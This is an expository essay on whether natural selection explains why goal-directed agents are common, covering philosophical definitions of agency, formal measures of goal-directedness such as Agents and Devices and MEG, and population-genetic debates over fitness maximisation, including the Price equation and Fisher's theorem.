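# Does selection explain why agents are common?

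## The claim and the steps it depends on

In biology, philosophy and economics, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. Most examples are living things, and the usual explanation for them is natural selection. *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (Ayala, 1970) argues that differential reproduction, a mechanistic process, accounts for the end-directed structures and processes in organisms. If that is right, agents are common because selection makes them. But the word "agent" covers several things, and selection explains some of them far more easily than others.

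A marble released on the side of a bowl settles at the bottom, a bacterium swims towards sugar, and a person plans a trip to another city and goes. Each process ends in a particular place and would have ended there from a different start, but the mechanisms differ. The marble needs only gravity and the shape of the bowl. The bacterium swims in fairly straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so on average it drifts towards the sugar. The traveller has the destination in mind before setting out, and will cancel the trip if the reason for going disappears.

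One can describe the marble, the bacterium and the traveller in two ways. A device description gives the output that follows each input, such as how often the bacterium tumbles after a given change in concentration. A goal description names what the system aims at and leaves the observer to work out the details. A system is agentic when the goal description is shorter or predicts better. For the marble, a line of mechanics predicts everything that "it wants to reach the bottom" does, and more precisely. Nobody has a usable device description of the traveller. The bacterium lies somewhere between, and formal measures exist for cases like it.

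### Three strengths of "agentic"

In the weakest sense of the word "agent", an agent needs only adaptations, which are traits that evolved because they confer a fitness advantage. Wilson's review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a 2018 book by the philosopher Samir Okasha, uses the cactus to show how far biologists stretch the language of agency. They treat the plant as an agent with the goal of surviving, and the spines that keep animals from eating it as its strategy, although a cactus does no means-end reasoning. The biologist Ernst Mayr would not have called the spines goal-directed. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) explains that in Mayr's scheme goals belong to processes and behaviours, which can stop when they reach an endpoint. It makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is.

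Behaviour that homes in on an endpoint is a stronger requirement, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel gave a well-known account of it in 1977. On his view, a goal-directed process has plasticity (it can reach the same end by different paths and from different starts) and persistence (it stays on course when disturbed, because the system makes compensating internal adjustments). His example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds near 90%. The bacterium qualifies, and the marble nearly does, since it reaches the bottom of the bowl from any point on the side and returns there after a nudge. To exclude the marble, Nagel borrowed a further condition, "orthogonality", which requires, roughly, that the disturbance and the correction can vary independently. They cannot in the bowl, because the marble's position on the slope determines the force that pulls it back.

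Okasha finds this condition obscure and doubts that any definition based on outward behaviour will work. Such a definition would have to exclude the marble, single out one goal among the many that fit the same movements, and allow for failure, since a salmon heading for its natal stream has a goal even when the stream has dried up. Mayr instead looked inside the organism, and called a process goal-directed when an evolved program, written mainly in the genes, guides it to its endpoint. Nagel replied that such a program controls the knee reflex, which intuitively has no goal. Okasha's objection seems more damaging. He argues that gene expression depends so heavily on environmental triggers that "program" is at best a metaphor. But he thinks Mayr's idea that some inner state represents the endpoint is worth keeping.

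In the strongest sense of the word, an agent has an internal goal representation, which is a state inside the system that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. In the simplest case, the system compares this state with its actual condition and changes its condition to match. The representation need not be conscious, and on a generous reading a thermostat's dial setting counts as one, so people who study animals want a stricter test. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed one for rats that press a lever for food. The experimenter conditions the rat to find the food unattractive, then checks whether it still presses the lever. A rat that still presses is acting from habit, while one that stops was pressing to get the food. Dickinson also required that the animal learn the new connection when the experimenter ties the reward to a different action, which Okasha thinks is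 too strict.

Experiments are necessary here because behaviour without a plan can look exactly like planning. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles while hunting, even when the detour hides the prey from view, and they appear to scan the ground before they start. According to experiments Okasha recounts, the spider uses a rule of thumb in which the presence or absence of horizontal lines in its field of vision determines which way it moves at each moment. Someone who assumed the spider had a plan might predict its route quite well but would still be wrong about the mechanism.

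### The stance an observer takes

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) explains how a goal description can be useful even when its literal truth is in doubt. Its example is a person playing chess against a computer. From the physical stance, the player would predict the next move from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their programmers to predict this way. The player can still take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has certain information and the goal of winning, working out the most rational move given both, and predicting that move. This calculation is the same whether or not the machine "really" has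 beliefs.

The prediction depends on the assumption that the system's design is close to optimal, and for living things Dennett bases that assumption on natural selection. He imagines a distant planet where things move about, multiply and decay, but may otherwise be nothing like humans. He argues that if these creatures evolved by natural selection, they will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them propagate. A visitor who has worked out what they need and what endangers them can therefore expect to make useful predictions by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. Dennett acknowledges that the assumption of optimal design is "grounded in faith in natural selection". Much of the dispute about selection and agency is about how far that faith is justified.

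The reverse inference, from a successful goal description to a history of selection, fails. Dennett noted in *True Believers* (1981) that the stance works on people, clams, thermostats and apple trees that are "cautious" about blossoming. It even works on lightning, which selection did not shape. An electrician described lightning to him as always wanting the best way to ground and sometimes getting tricked into second best. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a test for such cases, on which a goal explanation is justified when it unites behaviours that no single mechanism unites. An animal that seeks food in many ways, on many different cues, passes this test, but a thermostat fails because one mechanism produces everything it does.

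Some of the impression that agents are everywhere may also come from observers. Okasha takes seriously the many psychological studies suggesting that humans, from a young age, see purpose where there is none and prefer purposive descriptions to mechanistic ones. He adds that the processes people group together as goal-directed have little in common in how they work. For example, knowing how a salamander regrows a limb doesn't help a biologist explain how a salmon finds its stream. Asking whether a goal description predicts better or is shorter than a mechanistic one partly guards against this bias, since a goal that observers merely project adds words without improving predictions.

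### What natural selection requires

The conditions for natural selection are surprisingly thin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, names three, in a passage that Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: the variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
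- Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to future generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population changes. The conditions don't require genes, a struggle over scarce resources, or a goal. Two strains of bacteria that divide at different speeds meet them, even when they have more broth than they can use. Populations or whole communities might also meet them, and processes other than natural selection, such as competition among firms, meet them to varying degrees.

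Lewontin also reports experiments on RNA molecules, which are much simpler than bacteria. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the molecules with the enzyme that copies them and let the copying run. Under suitable conditions, mutants that copied faster took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that interferes with copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 for the original; without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minute. This resistance is an adaptation by any ordinary standard, yet nothing in the test tube seems to seek anything. Lewontin's conditions are therefore enough to produce the weakest strength of agency, even in a system this simple, but are not enough on their own to produce the others.

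Explanations by selection and by mechanism also answer different questions. If asked why worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, a biologist may reply that they want to rear the queen's offspring instead. This is an evolutionary (or "ultimate") explanation, which gives the advantage that made the behaviour spread. The mechanical (or "proximate") explanation describes hormones and a nervous system that Okasha considers too simple for wants of this kind. The "want" in the evolutionary explanation is shorthand for the function of the behaviour, so we can't infer from it what goes on inside the bee.

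### How common agents are

"Common" could refer to the number of individual agents, the number of species, their share of living matter, or the number of times agency evolved separately. It could also mean that a selection process, if started again, would probably produce agents. The claim about selection depends on this last sense, which is the hardest to measure. A census of living things gives a rough idea of the other senses.

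Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, drew on hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each kingdom of life contains. The total is about 550 gigatons. Plants hold about 450, bacteria 70, fungi 12, archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) 7, single-celled protists 4 and animals 2. Animals make up less than 0.4% of the carbon in living things. The estimate for animals is uncertain by a factor of five, but even at the top of that range their share would be only about 2%.

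If adaptations suffice for agency, all 550 gigatons count. If agency requires behaviour that reaches an end despite disturbance, most of the total probably still counts, because plants grow towards light and bacteria swim up gradients, though the figure includes much material that shows little or no such behaviour. Around 70% of plant biomass is stems and trunks, mostly wood, and some 90% of bacterial biomass is deep underground, where cells may take months to thousands of years to turn over. If agency requires internal goal representations, the total falls steeply. On the generous assumption that every mammal and bird has them and nothing else does, Bar-On and colleagues' figures give less than 0.2 gigatons, about 0.03% of the total, and most of that is livestock and people. Humans alone account for 0.06 gigatons.

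Carbon is a crude measure that gives trees a lot of weight. Counting species would give more weight to insects, with about a million species described, and whether insects represent their goals is disputed. All these organisms also share one ancestry on one planet, so they are poor evidence about what selection would do elsewhere. Still, the census is evidence against any simple claim that selection pushes everything towards planning, because most of what selection has produced survives without it.

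### The chain from selection to agents

Some biologists and philosophers reject the explanation from the other side. They hold that agency is present in every organism and that neither mechanism nor natural selection can explain it. DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, examine this position and find it theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. If they are right, selection remains the natural place to look, and the argument from selection to agents is worth writing out in full:

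1. Selection favours heritable traits that raise fitness, the expected number of descendants or copies.
2. After many generations, the results look like maximisation: organisms behave as a maximiser of some quantity would, whatever mechanism produces the behaviour.
3. The traits of one unit, usually the organism, all serve one overall goal. Okasha calls this unity of purpose.
4. A system that seeks the goal, and adjusts when conditions change, does better than a system with fixed responses.
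5. Seeking goals well requires consistent preferences and an internal model of what actions lead to.

The first step is close to a restatement of Lewontin's conditions. If maximisation and unity of purpose hold, they justify describing the cactus as an agent. The advantage of goal-seeking control would explain the step from the cactus to the bacterium, and the need for consistency and internal models would explain the step from there to the traveller. Selection does not guarantee these later steps. Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that no general theoretical result shows selection to maximise fitness, so the case has to rest on evidence about particular organisms. Nor does every organism need goal-seeking control, since spines are a fixed response and have served cacti well.

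A system selected for X does not necessarily pursue X, though many people assume this without noticing. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright illustrated the difference with freshwater plankton that change their depth over the course of each day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the movement tracks light intensity. But the behaviour spread because of an advantage linked to something else that varies with light. Wright thought this was oxygen, though Okasha corrects him and says it was more likely escape from predators. A lamp over the tank can therefore move the plankton when no predator has come or gone. The movement is even less directly tied to fitness, since plankton cannot respond to their expected number of descendants. Even where every step of the chain holds, the goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may be a local stand-in for what selection favoured.

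## How to tell whether a goal description is the better one

For a small enough system, counting bits shows which description is shorter. Suppose a walker on a 10-by-10 grid moves one cell up, down, left or right at each step. A device description can list the walker's move from each cell. Specifying one of four moves takes 2 bits, so the list takes 200 bits for all 100 cells. If the walker takes a shortest route to one particular cell, a goal description can name that cell in log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits. It must also include a planner, a procedure that finds a shortest route from any cell to any target on a given map.

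The planner may take many bits to describe. Among other things, it needs a rule for ties, because on an open grid two moves are equally good from each of the 81 cells, out of 100, that share neither a row nor a column with the target. If the planner takes 500 bits, the goal description comes to about 507, which is longer than the 200-bit table. But the table holds for only one arrangement of walls. If the walls move, the walker takes new routes and the observer needs another 200-bit table, while the target and the planner stay the same. After three layouts the tables total 600 bits and the goal description is still about 507. A walker that always tries to go east takes only 2 bits to describe, whatever the layout, so a goal description saves nothing.

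The count depends on what qualifies as a device description. On an open grid, "go to column 7, then to row 4" reproduces a walker's moves in far fewer than 200 bits. A longer rule could also account for walls, and a long enough rule would contain the planner and the target, which would effectively make it a goal description. Any such measure therefore has to limit what device descriptions may contain, and the limit affects the result.

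### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a problem in probability. An efficient code gives an event of probability P a length of −log₂ P bits, so looking for the shorter description is much the same as looking for the hypothesis that makes the behaviour more probable. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a set of possible devices, each of which assigns probabilities to the next output given everything that has happened so far. Weight them by a prior and average. The result, M_d, is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is some device.
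2. Do the same for a set of agents. Each agent has a utility function, takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε, and makes a mistake with probability ε. Averaging over goals and error rates gives M_g.
3. Start from even odds and apply Bayes' rule. The probability that the system is an agent is M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a gridworld with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the balloons). This gives 24 contexts and more than 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. For each of five trajectories, the table gives the negative natural logarithm of its probability under each hypothesis. A lower value is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

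| What the system did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Changed its target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a reactive device would rarely get there. Another trajectory, which followed the walls, strongly favours the device hypothesis, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn" describes it much better than a desire to avoid walls does.

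Two of the results depend heavily on which hypotheses are compared. The system that changed its target looks like an agent only because Orseau and colleagues used a set of agents that occasionally switch goals. With agents that never switch goals, the same trajectory scores 92.14 (lower is better), and the device hypothesis fits better. The random trajectory got a 92% probability of being a device, but the method assumes that one of the two hypotheses is right, and neither describes this system well. Guessing each of the four moves with equal probability would have scored 138.6, which is better than either hypothesis.

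The theory also allows a much larger set of devices, consisting of all computer programs, weighted by length. One of these programs is an interpreter that turns any goal into the behaviour that serves it. A device description therefore never has to be longer than the goal description by more than the length of the interpreter, which is the problem of the planner hidden inside the table. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time as well as length. But if agents' planning time is still not penalised, everything may come out as an agent, so they propose to compensate by, for example, doubling the number of bits counted for an agent's utility function. This is a reasonable patch, though it is hard to see why the right factor should be two.

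### How much a goal predicts

A yes-or-no choice between hypotheses works badly for borderline cases. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how much a goal helps to predict what a system does, compared with guessing. They call this maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, at even odds. The mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. The hypothesis is that it gets a utility of +1 from having the cheese and −1 from missing it. To turn this into a prediction, MacDermott and colleagues model agents at every level of competence. For each level of average utility that is possible, they take the most random policy (a rule assigning probabilities to actions) that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and how well the agent does. In this case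 each policy chooses an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where U is the utility the action leads to and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. The score is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{D}\Big(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy the system actually follows, π′ ranges over the modelled agents, D ranges over the decisions, Pa_D is the information available at each decision, and n_D is the number of options. For the mouse, the best match is β = ln 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves under this model is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

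MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, that random behaviour scores zero, and that no system scores above zero for an outcome it can't affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the hypothesis that it cares about the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly. Larger problems allow higher scores because they involve more decisions, each of which can add evidence.

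"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG, a score for how well pursuit of a goal predicts a policy, in CliffWorld. This is a grid of 4 by 10 cells where an agent must get from the top left corner to the top right without stepping on the cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it an extra cell upwards. Enlarging the goal from one cell to three lowered the optimal policy's score for the true reward from 37.8 to 16.8, and with four cells the score was 18.9. Many policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. When a neural network instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the scores stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal cells and so looked like pursuit of those cells alone. An observer who saw only the behaviour would therefore infer a narrower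 goal than the reward specified.

A second test mixed random moves into the policy. With 10% random moves, the score for the true reward was only 2.4, although the search still found a utility function that scored 26.1. With 50%, the two scores were 0.20 and 2.9. The drop to 2.4 seems very steep for a policy that is still mostly optimal. It probably happens because the modelled agents make serious mistakes much less often than minor ones, whereas random moves are as likely to take a walker over the cliff as anywhere else. MEG may therefore underrate a purposeful system whose mistakes don't follow the modelled pattern.

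According to one of the theorems, if a decision influences a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. For example, if an animal's foraging affects its number of offspring only through how much it eats, "it seeks food" will score at least as well as "it seeks offspring". An observer who judges goal descriptions only by how well they predict behaviour will therefore tend to find goals close to the behaviour, whatever the behaviour was selected for.

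Researchers have since applied such measures to language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores a model on how fully it uses its capabilities, where 0 means random performance and 1 means full use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models moving around grids acted less optimally as the grids got larger and had more obstacles.

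### Changing what actions do

Both measures judge a system by its observed behavior, which can mislead. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the method of Orseau and colleagues could classify the rock as an agent. It also points out that a system's behavior can't be compressed when it consists of a single binary choice, since one bit already describes it.

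Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

Their example is another mouse, this time on three squares with some ice. The mouse starts in the middle and ends up on the side it chose 75% of the time. Otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose, going left becomes the better choice. An agent that has had time to learn about the change will switch.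 The algorithms of Kenton and colleagues can use enough experiments like this to identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the objectives these decisions serve.

The walls on the 100-cell grid provide a similar test. A walker with a fixed table bumps into a new wall, while a walker that plans finds a way round it, and the goal description also begins to save bits at this point. To take an example from nature, "they keep away from predators" might predict the movement of plankton in a lake as well as "they keep the light constant" does, but not under a lamp. MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG as it stands has this weakness, and suggest computing it under interventions too.

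The adaptation test has an odd result for simple devices. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on in the cold, so it isn't an agent. But the designers would have built a different thermostat had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The same seems to apply to bacteria. If sugar became poisonous, a single cell would probably keep swimming towards it, but selection could favour lineages that turned away. On this test, the lineage under selection adapts, while the cell does so only partly or not at all.

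MacDermott and colleagues object that the test requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", meaning settings that determine how other variables behave. One can draw the same causal model with or without these labels, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the labelled version. It also returns only a yes or no, whereas MEG gives a degree of goal-directedness. These are real drawbacks, but a test that changes the consequences of actions can identify a lucky rock, which observation alone can't do.

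### The objection that everything maximises something

The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because one can assign a utility of 1 to exactly what the system does and 0 to everything else. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°, which an observer can describe as having that goal. The paper also cites a classical result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is optimal, so this reward is consistent with any behaviour.

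McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a version of the point. They ask which systems one can interpret as acting optimally in some imagined environment to make some success event happen at least once. The environment stands for what the system believes and the success event for what it wants. One might expect only special systems to qualify, but they all do, if only trivially. The systems that some interpretation picks out uniquely are exactly the deterministic ones. The reason is that a system can randomise between two moves and still be optimal only if both are equally good, and then a system that always made one of them would be optimal too. (Limits on memory can break this rule.)

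Their framework also affects how we can attribute beliefs to a system. Suppose a walker is looking for a prize in one of two cells and can't sense whether it has found it. After visiting the first cell, it should go to the second, as if it had learned that the first was empty. It hasn't learned this, but if the prize was in the first cell, it has already succeeded and nothing it does now matters. So we can treat an optimal system as updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, as long as we also assume that it hasn't yet succeeded. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a related approach and checks whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with having beliefs and acting optimally on them. This requirement is useful, but it can't by itself separate an informative goal from a trivial one.

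The usual reply to the objection is to count bits. Suppose a walker on the 100-cell grid makes moves that follow no pattern. The table of its moves takes 200 bits. A utility function that rewards it for making those moves has to list them, so the goal description also takes 200 bits, plus the bits for the planner. The reward that is zero everywhere takes almost no bits to state, but it rules out no moves, so the observer still needs the 200 bits to say what the walker does. A goal description is better only if the goal is short and also narrows down the behaviour, and for most possible tables no such goal exists.

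MacDermott and colleagues block the trivial goals differently, by letting the observer choose which outcomes the utility function may depend on and leave out the system's own actions. If the actions are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so they don't think it would be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs.

I think the bit-counting reply refutes the claim that goal descriptions are always empty. It doesn't show that there is one correct measure of length, and much of the remaining dispute is about whether there is one.

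### Whether the pattern is in the system or the observer

In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that data contain a pattern if they can be described in fewer bits than it takes to list them one by one, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. On this view, the walker's goal is a fact about the walker. But Dennett also allowed that two observers might rely on different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate, without either being wrong.

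Abel and colleagues go further and argue that agency always depends on a frame of reference. To decide whether a system is an agent, an observer has to choose where its boundary lies, which variables could count as causes of its actions, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They regard these choices as arbitrary. They acknowledge that their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

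The grid example suggests that the choice of frame matters a lot in some cases and little in others. Suppose one observer can describe a planner in 100 bits and another needs 1,000. The goal description wins on the first layout for the first observer, but only from the sixth for the second, when the tables reach 1,200 bits and the goal description takes 1,007. From then on, both observers must prefer the goal description of the traveller, and its advantage grows with every further layout. A thermostat's behaviour never varies enough to show which description is simpler, so observers can reasonably disagree about it. Orseau and colleagues accordingly treat it as a case where both descriptions are about equally simple.

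Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections to MEG are weak. In one example, a black hole will swallow a mouse whichever way it goes, so random movement is as good as any other for "collecting" the black hole. But MEG is zero when every policy achieves the same utility, which seems right. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given the networks' weights could not tell which task each had learned. These were linear networks sorting synthetic data points, so the result is weak evidence about systems that plan.

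Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its run fits all of these. The same ambiguity arose in CliffWorld, where a policy trained on a wide goal seemed to pursue a narrow one. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) separates two sources of this uncertainty. Different goals may lead to the same behaviour, in which case watching for longer doesn't help, or different behaviours may happen to produce the same trajectory, in which case watching for longer might help. If a walker's route has narrowed its target from 100 cells to 25, the observer has learned 2 of the 6.6 bits needed to identify the cell, and later moves may or may not reveal the rest. But an observer who can't tell which of the 25 cells the walker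 is heading for can still have excellent evidence that it is heading for one of them.

People are also quick to see goals without doing any of this arithmetic. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle, and almost all of them described characters with motives. The shapes had no motives, but a story about motives may still be the shortest summary of the film, because people arranged the movements. A projected goal can therefore be a good description too.

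Biologists argue about whether thinking of things as agents does harm in their own field. In a 2009 book, Godfrey-Smith associated thinking of evolution as a contest between agents with "Darwinian paranoia" and called it "something of a trap", although he granted that it has real heuristic power. Dennett replied that he had expected many bad examples and found none in the book. In *Agential thinking* (2021), Veit thinks that Dennett overstates his case but is right to ask for examples of biologists misled by such thinking. Veit defines agential thinking as modelling an entity or process as choosing in order to achieve a goal, and argues that biologists should be slower to use it because of its psychological pull. The definition is useful because it covers natural selection itself, which writers often describe as if it were choosing. Selection has no foresight, so describing it as a planner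 would lead to wrong predictions wherever the route to a better design passes through worse ones.

Measurements in bits can settle some of these disputes but not others, because biologists attribute goals for different purposes. Okasha distinguishes claims about where a process ends up, claims about what an animal represents, and the practice of treating an evolved organism as if it were a rational agent pursuing fitness. The measures in this section address the first kind but don't settle the second, as the *Portia* spider's unplanned detours show. An example of the third is the explanation that female rats kill malformed offspring because they know the offspring won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Whether that is a good explanation depends on whether selection tends to produce organisms that behave as if they were maximising fitness.

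## Whether natural selection produces fitness maximisers

Textbooks of behavioural ecology, which explains behaviour by its effects on survival and reproduction, often assume that natural selection produces animals that behave as if they were maximising fitness. Most population geneticists, who study mathematically how genes spread, doubt that anyone can justify this assumption. Part of the trouble is that biologists use the word "maximise" for four different claims, which the philosopher Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, separates and labels:

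- MAX-A: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum.
- MAX-B: when a population is not at equilibrium, selection reliably pushes its mean fitness up.
- MAX-C: a population is at a stable equilibrium if and only if every organism has the phenotype (the body and behaviour) that maximises its own fitness, out of those that are feasible.
- MAX-D: when a population is not at equilibrium, selection reliably pushes it towards a state where every organism has such a phenotype.

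MAX-A and MAX-B belong to a picture that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. In this picture, selection pushes a population uphill on a landscape, where height is the population's mean fitness, until it reaches a peak. MAX-C and MAX-D matter more for agency because they concern what individual organisms do. Birch argues in *Fitness maximization* that none of the four claims entails any of the others, although they look alike. Two small examples show how some of the claims can be true while others are false.

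### Sickle cells and the prisoner's dilemma

One of the genes for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, has a normal allele (version), A, and a sickle allele, S. Everyone inherits one copy of the gene from each parent. Two copies of S cause sickle-cell anaemia, but a single copy protects against malaria. Suppose that in a malarial region AA people have a fitness of 0.9, AS people 1 and SS people 0.2.

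Let q be the frequency of S. If people mate at random, a copy of A is paired with another A with probability 1 − q and with an S with probability q, so its average fitness is 0.9(1 − q) + q. The average fitness of a copy of S is (1 − q) + 0.2q. The frequencies stop changing when these two are equal, at q = 1/9. Out of every 81 newborns, 64 are then AA, 16 are AS and one is SS. About 80% of people lack the fittest genotype, AS, and selection can't make everyone AS, because on average only half the children of two AS parents are AS.

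The mean fitness at this equilibrium is 0.911, the highest that any mixture of the two alleles can give under random mating. A population of only AS people would have a mean fitness of 1, but only for one generation. A quarter of their children would be AA and a quarter SS, so the mean would drop to 0.775. Selection would then raise it to 0.911, while the share of people with the fittest genotype, AS, fell from 50% to 20%.

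In a prisoner's dilemma, two animals meet and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each has 3 offspring, and if both defect, each has 1. If only one defects, it has 5 and the cooperator has none. Offspring behave as their parent did. When a fraction x of the population cooperates and animals meet at random, a cooperator has 3x offspring on average and a defector has 1 + 4x. Defectors therefore have 1 + x more offspring than cooperators, so they take over. As x falls from 1 to 0, the population's average number of offspring, 1 + 3x − x², falls from 3 to 1. Yet once every animal defects, each is playing its best response to the others, since a lone cooperator would have no offspring instead of 1. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

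| Claim | Sickle-cell population | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| MAX-A (mean fitness, equilibrium) | Holds: 0.911 is the maximum | Fails: the average payoff ends at its minimum |
| MAX-B (mean fitness, change) | Holds under random mating: 0.775 rises to 0.911 | Fails: 3 falls to 1 |
| MAX-C (individual fitness, equilibrium) | Fails: 80% lack the best genotype | Holds: everyone plays a best response |
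| MAX-D (individual fitness, change) | Fails: the share with the best genotype falls from 50% to 20% | Holds: defection always spreads |

An observer could predict the animals in the prisoner's dilemma very well by assuming that each one maximises its own number of offspring, even though the population is as badly off as it can be. The same assumption would give wrong predictions for most people in the sickle-cell population.

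### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

George Price published an equation in 1970 that describes how selection changes the average of any trait:

$$\Delta\bar p=\frac{1}{\bar w}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,p_i)+\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta p_i)\Big]$$

Here p_i is the trait value of individual i, for example the fraction of its copies of a gene that are of a certain type. Individual i has w_i offspring, and w̄ is the population average of w_i. Δp_i is the average trait value of the individual's offspring minus its own, and Δp̄ is the change in the population's average trait value from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with high values of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term, where E is an average over individuals, accounts for any bias in transmission from parent to offspring and is zero if there is none.

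In a prisoner's dilemma where half the animals cooperate, cooperators have 1.5 offspring on average and defectors have 3, so the mean is 2.25. If p is 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, the covariance between p and number of offspring is −0.375. Dividing this by the mean gives −1/6, so cooperators fall from a half of the population to a third. The Price equation holds exactly both here and in the sickle-cell population because it is a form of bookkeeping, and by itself it implies nothing about whether anything reaches a maximum.

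R. A. Fisher thought he had something stronger. He published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930 and regarded it as biology's counterpart to the second law of thermodynamics. The theorem uses the average effect of each allele on fitness. If W_ij is the fitness of an individual with alleles i and j, the average effects β_i and β_j are the numbers whose sum comes closest to W_ij across the whole population, by the method of least squares. Let P_i be the frequency of allele i now and P_i′ its frequency in the next generation. For one gene and separate generations, the theorem is

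$$\Delta_F\bar W=2\sum_i (P_i'-P_i)\,\beta_i=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{\bar W}$$

W̄ is the mean fitness, and the 2 is there because each individual has two copies of the gene. The additive genetic variance, σ_A², measures how much individuals differ in fitness when you add up the average effects of their alleles. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to prove that mean fitness never falls, and Wright took it to support his landscape. Fisher objected strongly to this interpretation, and in 1941 he constructed an example in which mean fitness falls.

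Price resolved the puzzle in 1972, and Warren Ewens brought Price's interpretation to the attention of population geneticists in 1989. On this interpretation, the theorem is exactly true, but Δ_F W̄ is only part of the change in mean fitness. It is the change that would occur if allele frequencies changed while the average effects stayed the same.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how much this leaves out. Since each animal has a single inherited type, the 2 disappears and the average effects are just the payoffs, 1.5 for cooperators and 3 for defectors. Their variance is 0.5625, and dividing by the mean of 2.25 gives a predicted rise of 0.25. After selection, a third of the animals are cooperators and two thirds are defectors, so the average would rise to 2.5 if each type's payoff stayed the same. But with fewer cooperators to meet, cooperators now get 1 and defectors about 2.33. This change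 in payoffs lowers the average by 0.61, for a net fall of 0.36, to 1.89.

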